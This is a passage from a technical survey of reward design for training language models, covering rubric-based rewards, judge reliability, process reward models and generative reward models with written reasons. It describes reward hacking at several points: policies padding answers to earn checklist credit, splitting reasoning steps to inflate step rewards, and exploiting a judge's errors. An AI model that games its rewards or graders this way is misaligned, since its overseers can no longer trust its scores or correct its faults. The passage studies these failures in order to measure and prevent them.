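Suppose a rubric gives correctness a weight of 5 and four minor items a weight of 2 each. A correct response that meets none of the minor items gets 5/13, or 0.38. A wrong response that meets all four gets 8/13, or 0.62, so training would favour the wrong response.

The bicarbonate rubric has the same weakness. A response that recommended 500 mEq instead of 150 but met every other item would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The correct dose is an essential item, which the instructions for writing these rubrics define as one without which the response is invalid, but missing it lowers the score by only 0.19.

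Raising the weight on correctness above 8 would rank the two responses in the first example correctly, but it wouldn't help when the policy can't yet answer the question. GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so if all of them are wrong, the weight on correctness cancels out. The minor items then determine which responses training reinforces.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect of such compensation in medical training. It used another language model to score Qwen models with 4 billion parameters on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" used criteria written for each conversation, much like those in training. "Appropriateness" used criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly, and none of these were used in training.

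| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same items, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

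Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in verbose text. Cutting responses by 42% barely improved appropriateness, so length was only part of the problem.

The reward contained this incentive before training. The researchers edited the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

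The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets every item in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. ProRubric recovered about 11 of the 28 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. The reward still adds up credit across groups, so a policy can gain by completing an easy one, and the trained policy's responses remained about three times as long as the starting model's.

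The harm from compensation varies by domain. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The drop was largest in medicine, where the policy could satisfy many checklist items just by mentioning something.

### Gates and preconditions

Other methods make the credit for one item depend on another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses essential criteria as gates when training a model on questions about images. If a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its reward is zero.

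Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, focus on items whose preconditions have failed. For example, a response may get credit for using evidence when its facts are wrong, or lose credit for omitting a medical disclaimer when it gave no medical advice. The judge can be right about each item and the total still makes no sense. In their method, GEAR, a language model first marks which items depend on which. The credit for item i is then

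q_i = p_i · Π_j [q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji]

where p_i is the judge's score for the item, j runs over its preconditions, and q_j is the estimated probability that precondition j holds. The factor λ_ji is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't: 0.6 for a weak precondition, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an item that applies only in a certain context. If the judge is evenly split on a strong precondition, the item keeps 60% of its credit.

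The table shows how the rules would treat the two responses from the first example. In the second row, correctness is grouped with two of the minor items, and the other two minor items form a second group. In the last row, correctness is a strong precondition for every minor item.

| Rule | Correct, no minor items | Wrong, all minor items |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Groups that must hold together | 0 | 0.31 |
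| Gate on correctness | 0.38 | 0 |
| Soft precondition | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Grouping halves the reward for the wrong response but still ranks it first, because the correct response completes neither group. The gate and the soft precondition both rank the correct response first, provided someone has identified correctness as the item the others depend on.

Strict gates have done poorly in direct comparisons. Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and averaged their scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The weighted sum scored 66.5, a strict gate using the same preconditions scored 64.1, and GEAR scored 73.3. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a veto rule and a rule that emphasises the lowest-scoring criterion. All three models they trained had lower average scores with either rule than with an equally weighted sum.

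All-or-nothing rewards often give GRPO no differences to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all of a rubric's items into a single group, about two thirds of the sampled sets contained only responses with the same reward. Strict gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained assessed 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, which had three criteria each on average. With ten criteria and independent errors, that 87.3% would fall to about 60%. Their gated method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but it also changed several other parts of the reward.

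GEAR's advantage is better supported than most. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the cases where they had a preference. They judged how well the responses fitted the rubric, not whether they were factually correct. Random preconditions did slightly worse than none, so the choice of links matters. Human checkers accepted 92% of a sample of 180 links, but they did not look for missing ones.

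### Why the written weights can mislead

An item's influence on the reward also depends on how well the judge can assess it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an item's gain as its average score on responses that meet it minus its average score on responses that don't. Suppose the judge passes 70% of the responses that meet an item and 30% of those that don't. The gain is 0.4, so a weight of 5 has the same average effect as a weight of 2 on an item the judge always gets right. An overseer who reads only the weights would overestimate this item's influence.

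The imbalance can be larger when the reward uses the judge's confidence, here the log of the ratio between its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". If three items have equal weights but gains of 20, 4 and 4, a response that meets only the first beats one that meets the other two. Fan and colleagues split the gap between two responses into three parts:

R₁ − R₂ = Δ̄(S₁ − S₂)/K + G + E

The first part depends on how many of the K items each response meets (S₁ and S₂), and Δ̄ is the average gain. G reflects whether the items met by only one of the responses have high or low gains, and E is the remaining error. With one 7-billion-parameter judge, the reward ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

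Fan and colleagues found that limiting extreme scores worked better than rescaling the items to make their gains equal. Limiting the scores raised the share of response sets that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 77.2%. Rescaling, which they did using the true labels, lowered it to 70.3%. Rescaling an item with a small gain also enlarges its errors. A policy trained with the limited scores reached 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained with the raw scores and 43.3 before training.

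Weights may also change during training. Huang and colleagues found that policies soon satisfy easy criteria such as fluency while harder ones lag behind, so their method keeps shifting weight towards criteria with room for improvement. It beat the best fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. An overseer explaining a score under this method would need the weights in use when the judge scored that response.

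### When the judge gets an item wrong

If a judge passes one response on a checklist item and fails another, the responses may differ or the judge may be inconsistent. One verdict per response isn't enough to tell which. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore had the judge check every item five times for each response. On HealthBench, more than 40% of the items' signals were unstable during training.

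Averaging helps by an amount that depends on φ, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response. The share of variation in the average of K verdicts that reflects stable differences between responses is

ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

When φ = 0.2, the share is 20% with one verdict and 56% with five. The method drops an item from a prompt's reward unless the evidence suggests that this share is at least half. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 49.7% on HealthBench, compared with 46.2% when training averaged five verdicts and kept every item. The method may drop an important requirement because the judge finds it hard to assess, although developers can protect chosen items from removal.

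A judge can also be consistent but wrong. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always choose its most likely next word, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Repeated checks average out the noise but leave the bias, which a policy can learn to exploit.

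*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this exploitation by having three leading models from different developers recheck the judge's verdicts. At regular intervals, it calculated the weighted share of the policy's newly credited items that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

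They sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited items by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the item had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge accepted something the response had left unstated, and in the other 29% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the specific claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors.

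Some checklist items don't need a judge's opinion. When the answer is a number, a time or a position in an image, Yu and colleagues have a language model copy the value from the response and a program compare it with the correct one. The model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't supply that value when the response doesn't. Adding the program left accuracy on ordinary responses at about 95%, but on responses written to fool the judge, it reduced undeserved credit from 21.2% to 18.0% of cases. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to how easily a policy can exploit it.

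### Are rubrics easier to audit?

The case for rubrics is strongest when overseers have the items, weights and individual verdicts, because they can then see exactly how the reward adds up and check each verdict against the response. "Does this recommend about 150 mEq?" is a much narrower question than whether a score of 3.0 is right, and a doctor could confirm the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues could count and classify their judge's errors because each verdict was a specific claim. A scalar reward model provides no such claims, and ArmoRM's sub-scores for broad qualities such as helpfulness are much harder to check.

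Comparing a rubric's items with their weights can also expose a fault before training. The published pitfall item in the bicarbonate example says that the response "does not mention" the risks of correcting too fast, and its weight of −1 makes it a penalty. But Gunjal and colleagues replaced the published weights with category weights and gave pitfalls +0.9, treating each pitfall item as a description of something a good response does. If they used the same wording in training, a judge that took it literally would have rewarded responses for leaving out the warning.

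A list of verdicts doesn't explain how the judge reached them, and the judge's written reasons may not describe what produced them. Overseers can still check a verdict against the response without knowing what caused it.

Omissions from the rubric are harder to handle, because a policy can exploit them even when every verdict is correct. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the starting model, while judges without it preferred the starting model. The gains came mostly from completeness and from items that check whether something is present, but factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined.

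They attribute this reversal to what the rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. The evidence supports both explanations. Changing only how the items were combined recovered at most 38% of the lost appropriateness, so something else must account for the rest. Judges without a rubric are not a reliable standard either. In science, one judge preferred the starting model to the policy trained on a weighted sum in 90% of comparisons, while another preferred it in 1%.

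Developers can add rubric items for the faults they discover, such as the failure clauses, or make the rubric harder to exploit by hiding parts of it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes random items from the reward at each training step, so a policy gains less from following a fixed template. Neither approach reveals an omission that nobody has noticed. To find one, overseers have to compare policies on criteria that were not used in training, as the medical experiment did with the physicians' criteria.

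Making the reward harder to game can also make it harder to interpret. In that experiment, the weighted sum gave overseers a verdict on every item but produced the least appropriate answers. One overall rating did about as well as ProRubric, which returns a single verdict for each group. Developers could train on the overall rating and separately record a verdict for each item, but those verdicts would no longer determine the reward.

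## Scores for individual reasoning steps

A process reward model gives each step in a chain of reasoning its own score, whereas rubrics and models like ArmoRM score separate qualities of the whole response. When a solution to a mathematics problem goes wrong, an overseer can look for the step where the score drops.

### From one label to many

An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer is right. With y = 1 for a right answer, y = 0 for a wrong one, and r for the model's estimated probability that the answer is right, training minimises

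loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A process reward model learns from a label y_i for each step i, and its loss adds up the same expression over the steps:

loss = −Σ_i [y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i)]

Suppose the first mistake in a five-step solution is in step 3. The outcome label is a single 0, which doesn't identify the cause of the failure. Labels of 1, 1 and 0 for the first three steps locate the mistake. Step scores also have a meaningful scale, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, because the loss fits each label separately. A score of 0.9 is an estimated probability, but the event it refers to depends on what the labels mean.

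Software usually splits a solution into steps at the line breaks and reads each step's score at its last token. To make the steps easier to separate, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) first trained a version of GPT-4 to write one step per line in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People then labelled about 800,000 steps from 75,000 of its solutions to competition problems, stopping at the first error in each solution.

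The resulting reward model selected one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its selection was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions each, its accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions, labelled by the large process model. Step labels again gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. The researchers did not train a policy to maximize any of these scores.

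They favored step labels partly for oversight, arguing that step-level feedback is easier for people to interpret and that it rewards reasoning people endorse instead of any reasoning that happens to produce the right answer.

### Correctness, promise and progress

A step score can measure correctness (whether the step is valid, given the steps before it), promise (how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from here) or progress (how much the step changed that likelihood). If p_t is the chance of success after step t, promise is p_t and progress is p_t − p_{t−1}. In this invented example, the solver starts with a 25% chance:

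| Step | Correct? | Promise | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chooses a method that works | Yes | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Makes a slip that the solver often corrects later | No | 0.65 | −0.10 |

A model that scores promise would rate the slip far above the accurate restatement. Unlike correctness, promise also depends on the solver, since a strong one may succeed from a position where a weak one would fail.

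In Lightman's labels, a "positive" step is correct and moves towards the solution, while a "neutral" step is correct but makes no progress. The score measures correctness if neutral steps count as good, and both correctness and progress if they count as bad. This choice changed the share of problems solved by less than a percentage point, so it is hard to tell from that share which of these a model's scores measure.

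### Labels from repeated attempts

Human step labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a probability by repeated sampling. A language model completes the solution from a given step several times, and a program checks each final answer. If 3 of 8 completions reach the right answer, the step gets a soft label of 3/8. Its hard label is 1 because at least one completion succeeded, and would be 0 if none had.

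Both labels measure a step's potential to lead to the correct answer, so a step that contains an error can still score well. For example, a step might contain the false claim that 12 × 8 = 98. If the solver redoes the multiplication in three of the eight completions, gets 96 and finishes correctly, the hard label marks the step as good.

If each completion has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, at least one of four will do so 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. This may be why the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd* became less accurate with more completions. On 160 hand-checked steps, accuracy was 86% with four completions. A correct step in a hard problem can also get a 0. If the solver has a 10% chance of success from that step, all eight completions will fail 43% of the time. The completions alone aren't enough to distinguish a correct step in a hard problem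 from a mistake that the solver sometimes repairs.

### Four ways to combine the steps

To choose between solutions or train a policy, developers usually turn the step scores back into one number. Take a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.95, and a rival that scores 0.6 on all four steps:

| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.23 | 0.13 |
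| Mean | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.60 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the first solution fails under the minimum and the product but passes under the mean and the last score. Only the minimum ranks the rival solution higher. An overseer who sees the four step scores but not the rule can't tell whether the 0.3 made the solution fail or had no effect.

Multiplying the step scores makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues defined their score. Longer solutions are penalised. If every step scores 0.95, a solution with four steps gets 0.81 and one with twelve gets 0.54.

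Promise scores shouldn't be multiplied, because each one already estimates final success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the last score for models with Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for models with labels from people or an LLM judge. The paper's results support this only loosely. One model trained on Math-Shepherd's data chose the right answer 65.4% of the time with the last score and 64.3% with the product. When a larger policy wrote the solutions, the product did slightly better, and Math-Shepherd's original model did best with the minimum.

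### ProcessBench and the first error

A reward model can choose a solution with the right answer without being able to find mistakes. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability directly with 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. The reward model has to identify the first step that contains an error or conclude that there is none. In one solution, the third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign.

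Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the errors, and at least three had to agree. About 30% of solutions failed this test and were left out, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on solutions with an error and b on solutions without one:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model can't get a high F1 score by approving every solution. One reward model recognised 95% of the correct solutions to the hardest problems but located only 4% of the errors, so its F1 score was 7.7.

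The annotations also show how often solutions with right answers contain errors in their reasoning. The share was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the competition problems in the MATH dataset, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models released in 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be different for current models.

A reward for right answers alone would reinforce solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *PRIME* (2026) reports that requiring sound reasoning as well as a right answer raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter policy from 37.1% to 41.7%.

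### The labelling method that wins depends on the test

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from different sources. They tested each on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, where the reward model picks one of eight solutions and gets credit if the final answer is right:

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
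| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, Lightman's data | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

On the new data, Monte Carlo labels did better than the judge's labels at selecting answers but worse at locating errors. Human labels did best on ProcessBench despite having the fewest examples, but those examples came from different problems and a different solver, so the labels may not account for the whole advantage. None of the four models beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

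The two tests disagree because best-of-8 checks only the final answer. A reward model that correctly gives a low score to faulty reasoning may therefore do worse on best-of-8 than one that misses the fault, if the final answer is right. *SAPO* (2026) similarly found that, over repeated rounds of training, verifiers became more accurate at labelling steps but worse at selecting answers.

To measure this tolerance, Zhang and colleagues tested models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four problem sets. A model trained on human labels located it in 38.2%, and none of the other open models they compared exceeded 28%.

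They improved on this by keeping a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo labels and an LLM judge agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and a model trained on it matched one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final models were trained on a larger collection filtered the same way, and located 53.9% of the hidden errors with 7 billion parameters and 58.1% with 72 billion. Making the Monte Carlo labels stricter instead, by requiring more than one successful completion for a step to count as good, made results worse on both tests.

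*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) offers another alternative to human labels, rewarding steps that move the solver towards the right answer. Its labels led to more reliable error detection on ProcessBench than Monte Carlo labels did.

### Drifting back to the outcome

A process reward model can score every step and still mostly evaluate the final answer. When step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the lowest score has the most influence on which solution is selected. Zhang and colleagues examined solutions selected by four open models and found that the lowest score was at the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of cases.

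This pattern probably doesn't reflect where the mistakes were. On Olympiad-level problems, faulty solutions in ProcessBench average almost nine steps, and many of the first errors come between the second and sixth steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to tuning reward models for best-of-N selection, which makes them more like outcome reward models. Monte Carlo labels could also produce it without such tuning, because once a solution has stated its answer, there is nothing left to complete, and the label for the final step records only whether the answer is right.

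In either case, the lowest-scoring step may not be the faulty one. An overseer who went straight to the final step might find a correct calculation based on an earlier mistake, or a correct answer that the model had wrongly doubted.

Outcome reward models can also evaluate individual steps. When Zhang and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model each solution one step at a time, the model scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several process reward models.

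### Verifiers that write a reason for each verdict

Newer step verifiers write out their checks before labelling the steps, much as some reward models now write critiques of whole responses. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times without seeing the right answer. A majority vote decided the label for each step, and a smaller model learned from written checks whose labels matched the vote on every step. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

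Showing the right answer to the model that wrote the checks gave worse training data than the vote did. The model tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when the final answer was wrong. The training labels can therefore make step scores drift towards outcomes, even when a model examines every step.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, use no step labels at all. Their verifier, TIPS, writes its reasoning, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the final answer. Training rewards only the last verdict. With 3,200 solutions, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench:

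| Verifier | Type | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ScalePRM, 14B | Trained, writes reasons | 65.7 |
| GenPRM, 32B | Trained, writes reasons | 77.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model, 72B | Trained, scores only | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompted | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompted | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B | Trained, writes reasons | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 87.9 |

The top-scoring model is a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. Both of the newer general-purpose models have since been superseded, so the best verifier available now may well outperform all of these.

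Written reasoning seems essential to gains like this one. In a test on another version of the same 4-billion-parameter model, training raised the ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned first, but by only 0.7 when it had to output labels directly. Fan and colleagues give a mathematical account of why a reward for the outcome can teach a model to check steps. Measured in bits, the information that the written reasoning carries about which steps are correct is at least

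U − E − G

where U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model starts writing, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to its error rate on outcomes, and G is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step's correctness were known. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally likely beforehand (U = 1), the model judges 10% of outcomes wrongly (E = 0.47), and the steps nearly determine the outcome (G = 0.2). The reasoning must then carry at least 0.33 bits about the steps. If G is 0.6, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

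The bound also allows for shortcuts, since U is small if a model can predict the outcome without checking the steps. Something like this may have happened with an older Qwen model, which kept getting better at judging outcomes while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell.

A model that detects errors better can still provide a worse training reward. ScalePRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench when it judged steps without giving reasons and 65.7 when it gave them. But policies trained against the version that gave reasons averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the version that didn't and 43.9% for a reward that checked the answer against the correct one. All three rewards were a single verdict on the solution, so the step labels affected training only through that verdict.

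### Where steps begin and end

Someone has to decide where each reasoning step begins and ends. Zheng and colleagues found that some models put line breaks between fragments of an argument, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph, so they had a language model redraw the boundaries before anyone labelled the solutions. In ordinary use, a reward model scores the steps as the policy divided them, and a low score on a long paragraph locates the error only roughly.

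A policy can also exploit the boundaries between steps. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward in which 40% depended on the share of steps marked correct. If one of four steps is wrong, that part of the reward is 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. Policies learned to split the correct steps into smaller ones. Splitting each of the three into three raises that part to 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36 without fixing the error. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, policies learned to put the entire solution into one step.

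Step labels can still help when a reward uses them selectively. The best formula Rahman and colleagues tried reinforced only the steps marked correct in successful solutions and penalised only those marked incorrect in failed ones. It averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the single verdict, but it needed a penalty to stop policies from inflating the number of steps.

### Faults that no single step contains

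Some errors are conflicts between steps that could each be reasonable alone. For example, one step of a proof may assume that x is positive and a later step may assume that x is negative. A low score on the later step would not show that it conflicts with the earlier one. Omissions are even harder to locate, because a proof that never considers the case x = 0 may contain no false step.

Scores after the first error are also hard to interpret. If a solution wrongly concludes that x = 2, the next step may apply valid algebra to the wrong value. Zheng and colleagues label only the first error because people could reasonably disagree about whether such a step is correct. Lightman's labellers also stopped at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues removed the later steps from their training data. Models trained this way still output a score for every step, but their training doesn't define what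 scores after a mistake should mean, so a second, independent mistake could easily go unnoticed.

These problems are worse outside mathematics. In AgentProcessBench, language models use tools over many turns, and the verifier has to find the first bad action. TIPS training raised one model's accuracy from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than on ProcessBench. Fan and colleagues suggest that agents often fail by omitting an action, gathering too little evidence or exploring unproductively, which need not involve a clearly invalid step and corresponds to a large G in their bound.

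*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that researchers have extended step verification to images and multi-turn agents, and SAPO includes tests on code. But the detailed evidence comes mostly from mathematics, where the final answer is easy to check. Developers most need a learned reward for responses such as condolence letters or career advice, which have no obvious sequence of inferences to score.

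Even an accurate step score shows only where an error is, not what it is. A score of 0.1 on the cosine step would direct an overseer to the right line, but the overseer would need some trigonometry to see the problem. Zheng and colleagues did not ask annotators to record error types because they considered consistent categories impractical. Verifiers that write reasons can name the mistake, but ProcessBench checks only the step number, so a verifier that picked the cosine step because of a nonexistent arithmetic error would get full credit.

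## Reward models that write out their reasons

A generative reward model writes an assessment of one or more responses and then gives a verdict. When comparing two answers about income tax, it might write that the first relies on a repealed rule and that the second is better. An overseer can learn much more from this than from a score of 3.0, provided that the repealed rule actually led to the verdict.

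### From an assessment to a reward

The model usually writes its verdict after the assessment, in a fixed format that software can read. The verdict either rates one response or chooses between two. Wu also describes semi-scalar reward models, which write a critique and compute a numerical score through a separate output layer.

Reinforcement learning still needs a number for each of the policy's responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* turns verdicts on pairs of responses into scores by running a double-elimination tournament. The policy learns only from those scores, not from the written reasons.

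Developers can prompt an ordinary language model to do this job or train one for it on preference pairs. In the usual training method, the model writes several judgments of the same pair. Each judgment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

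Suppose six of eight judgments choose the right response. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in a judgment gets that judgment's advantage. If three of the six right judgments only praised the formatting and the other three pointed out a factual error, training reinforces all six equally.

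Lucky guesses are common because there are only two possible verdicts, whereas guessing the answer to a mathematics problem almost never works. A model that finds the decisive difference in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be guesses.

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) changes the training objective by treating the written reasoning as an unobserved variable in the Bradley-Terry model and fitting the probability of people's choices. The paper reports consistent gains and warns that applying standard reinforcement learning to preference data can harm generalization. But people's choices still don't show which reasons were good.

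### Right verdict, human reason, real cause

Suppose people prefer response B because response A exceeds a word limit. Three judges agree with them:

| What led to the verdict | What the judge wrote | Right verdict? | Human reason? | Real cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word limit | A exceeds the word limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's emojis | A exceeds the word limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| B's emojis | B's emojis make it more appealing | Yes | No | Yes |

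Accuracy benchmarks can't distinguish these judges. Comparing their written reasons with people's reasons flags only the last judge, even though its explanation is faithful and would alert an overseer to a fault. The middle row shows the case that worried Jacovi and Goldberg, in which the judge's explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

### How often models give the reasons people give

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with those of human annotators. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explain their preferences, and had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate, specific points. Each comparison had three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

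The models under test listed a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before giving a verdict. Another language model matched these reasons to the human points and scored each match from 0 to 1, with no credit for vague remarks that didn't locate the problem. A reason could match only one point, so a single broad statement couldn't earn credit for several. Wang and colleagues define rationale consistency as

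average over comparisons of (total match score / number of human points)

One comparison concerned advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred response B, and their explanations yielded four points:

- Response A left out the product's name.
- Response A used hashtags, which are inappropriate for advertisements.
- Response A exceeded the character limit.
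- Response B left out the idea of playing in advance, which the request had asked for.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The reasons from o3 scored 3 out of 4, missing only the point about hashtags. The reasons from o3-mini matched none of the points. That model praised B's emojis and option labels and gave B credit for saying its ads were under 100 characters, but didn't check the length of either response's ads.

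Across 19 models, consistency generally rose with accuracy, but some equally accurate models differed widely in consistency. Overall, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people's reasons would match. The method also kept only the faults that annotators mentioned, so a model that explained its choice by citing the winner's strengths would get little credit. A model might also identify a real flaw the annotators missed. The choice of matching model seems to matter little, since two very different ones gave nearly identical scores (R² = 0.98).

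*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* asks how often a right verdict comes with a flawed critique. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3:

| Model | Right verdicts with flawed critiques |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 44% |

The first two are general-purpose models that newer versions have replaced, while RM-R1 is a specialized generative reward model. In one of the paper's examples, a judge rates two answers about the French Revolution as factually correct and picks the better structured one. The human annotator picked the same answer, but because the other contained historical errors.

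The same test on mathematics problems found very few right answers with invalid reasoning. ProcessBench's annotators found many more, but they looked for any faulty step and examined solutions from older models.

Both studies of judges measure how well a model's reasons agree with human reasons, not whether they are faithful, meaning that they actually produced the verdict. If o3-mini did choose B for its emojis, the reasons it gave were faithful and exposed a flaw in how it judges. o3 gave better reasons, but they may not have produced its verdict. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that conceals its aims during training. Their measurements don't show that any model concealed anything.

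### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang and colleagues next trained generative reward models on the reasons as well as the verdict. The reward for the reasons is their average precision,

R_reasons = Σ_k P(k) · m(k) / n

where k is a position in the model's list, m(k) is 1 if the reason there matches a human point and 0 otherwise, P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match, and n is the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and a model lists five reasons, three of which match. If the matches come first, the reward is 0.75. If they come last, it is 0.36. The model therefore gains by putting the most important reasons at the top.

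The total reward is this number multiplied by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. Rationale consistency rose under this combined reward and fell when only the verdict counted:

| Training reward | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The large gain is on the dataset that supplied the training examples. On creative writing, the combined reward mostly prevented a decline.

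Training on the verdict alone also raised the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. Training with the combined reward cut that share to almost zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verdict-only model often picks the winner first and then praises it. The pattern fits that explanation, but the model may also write praise because it is easy to write and nothing rewards a careful comparison.

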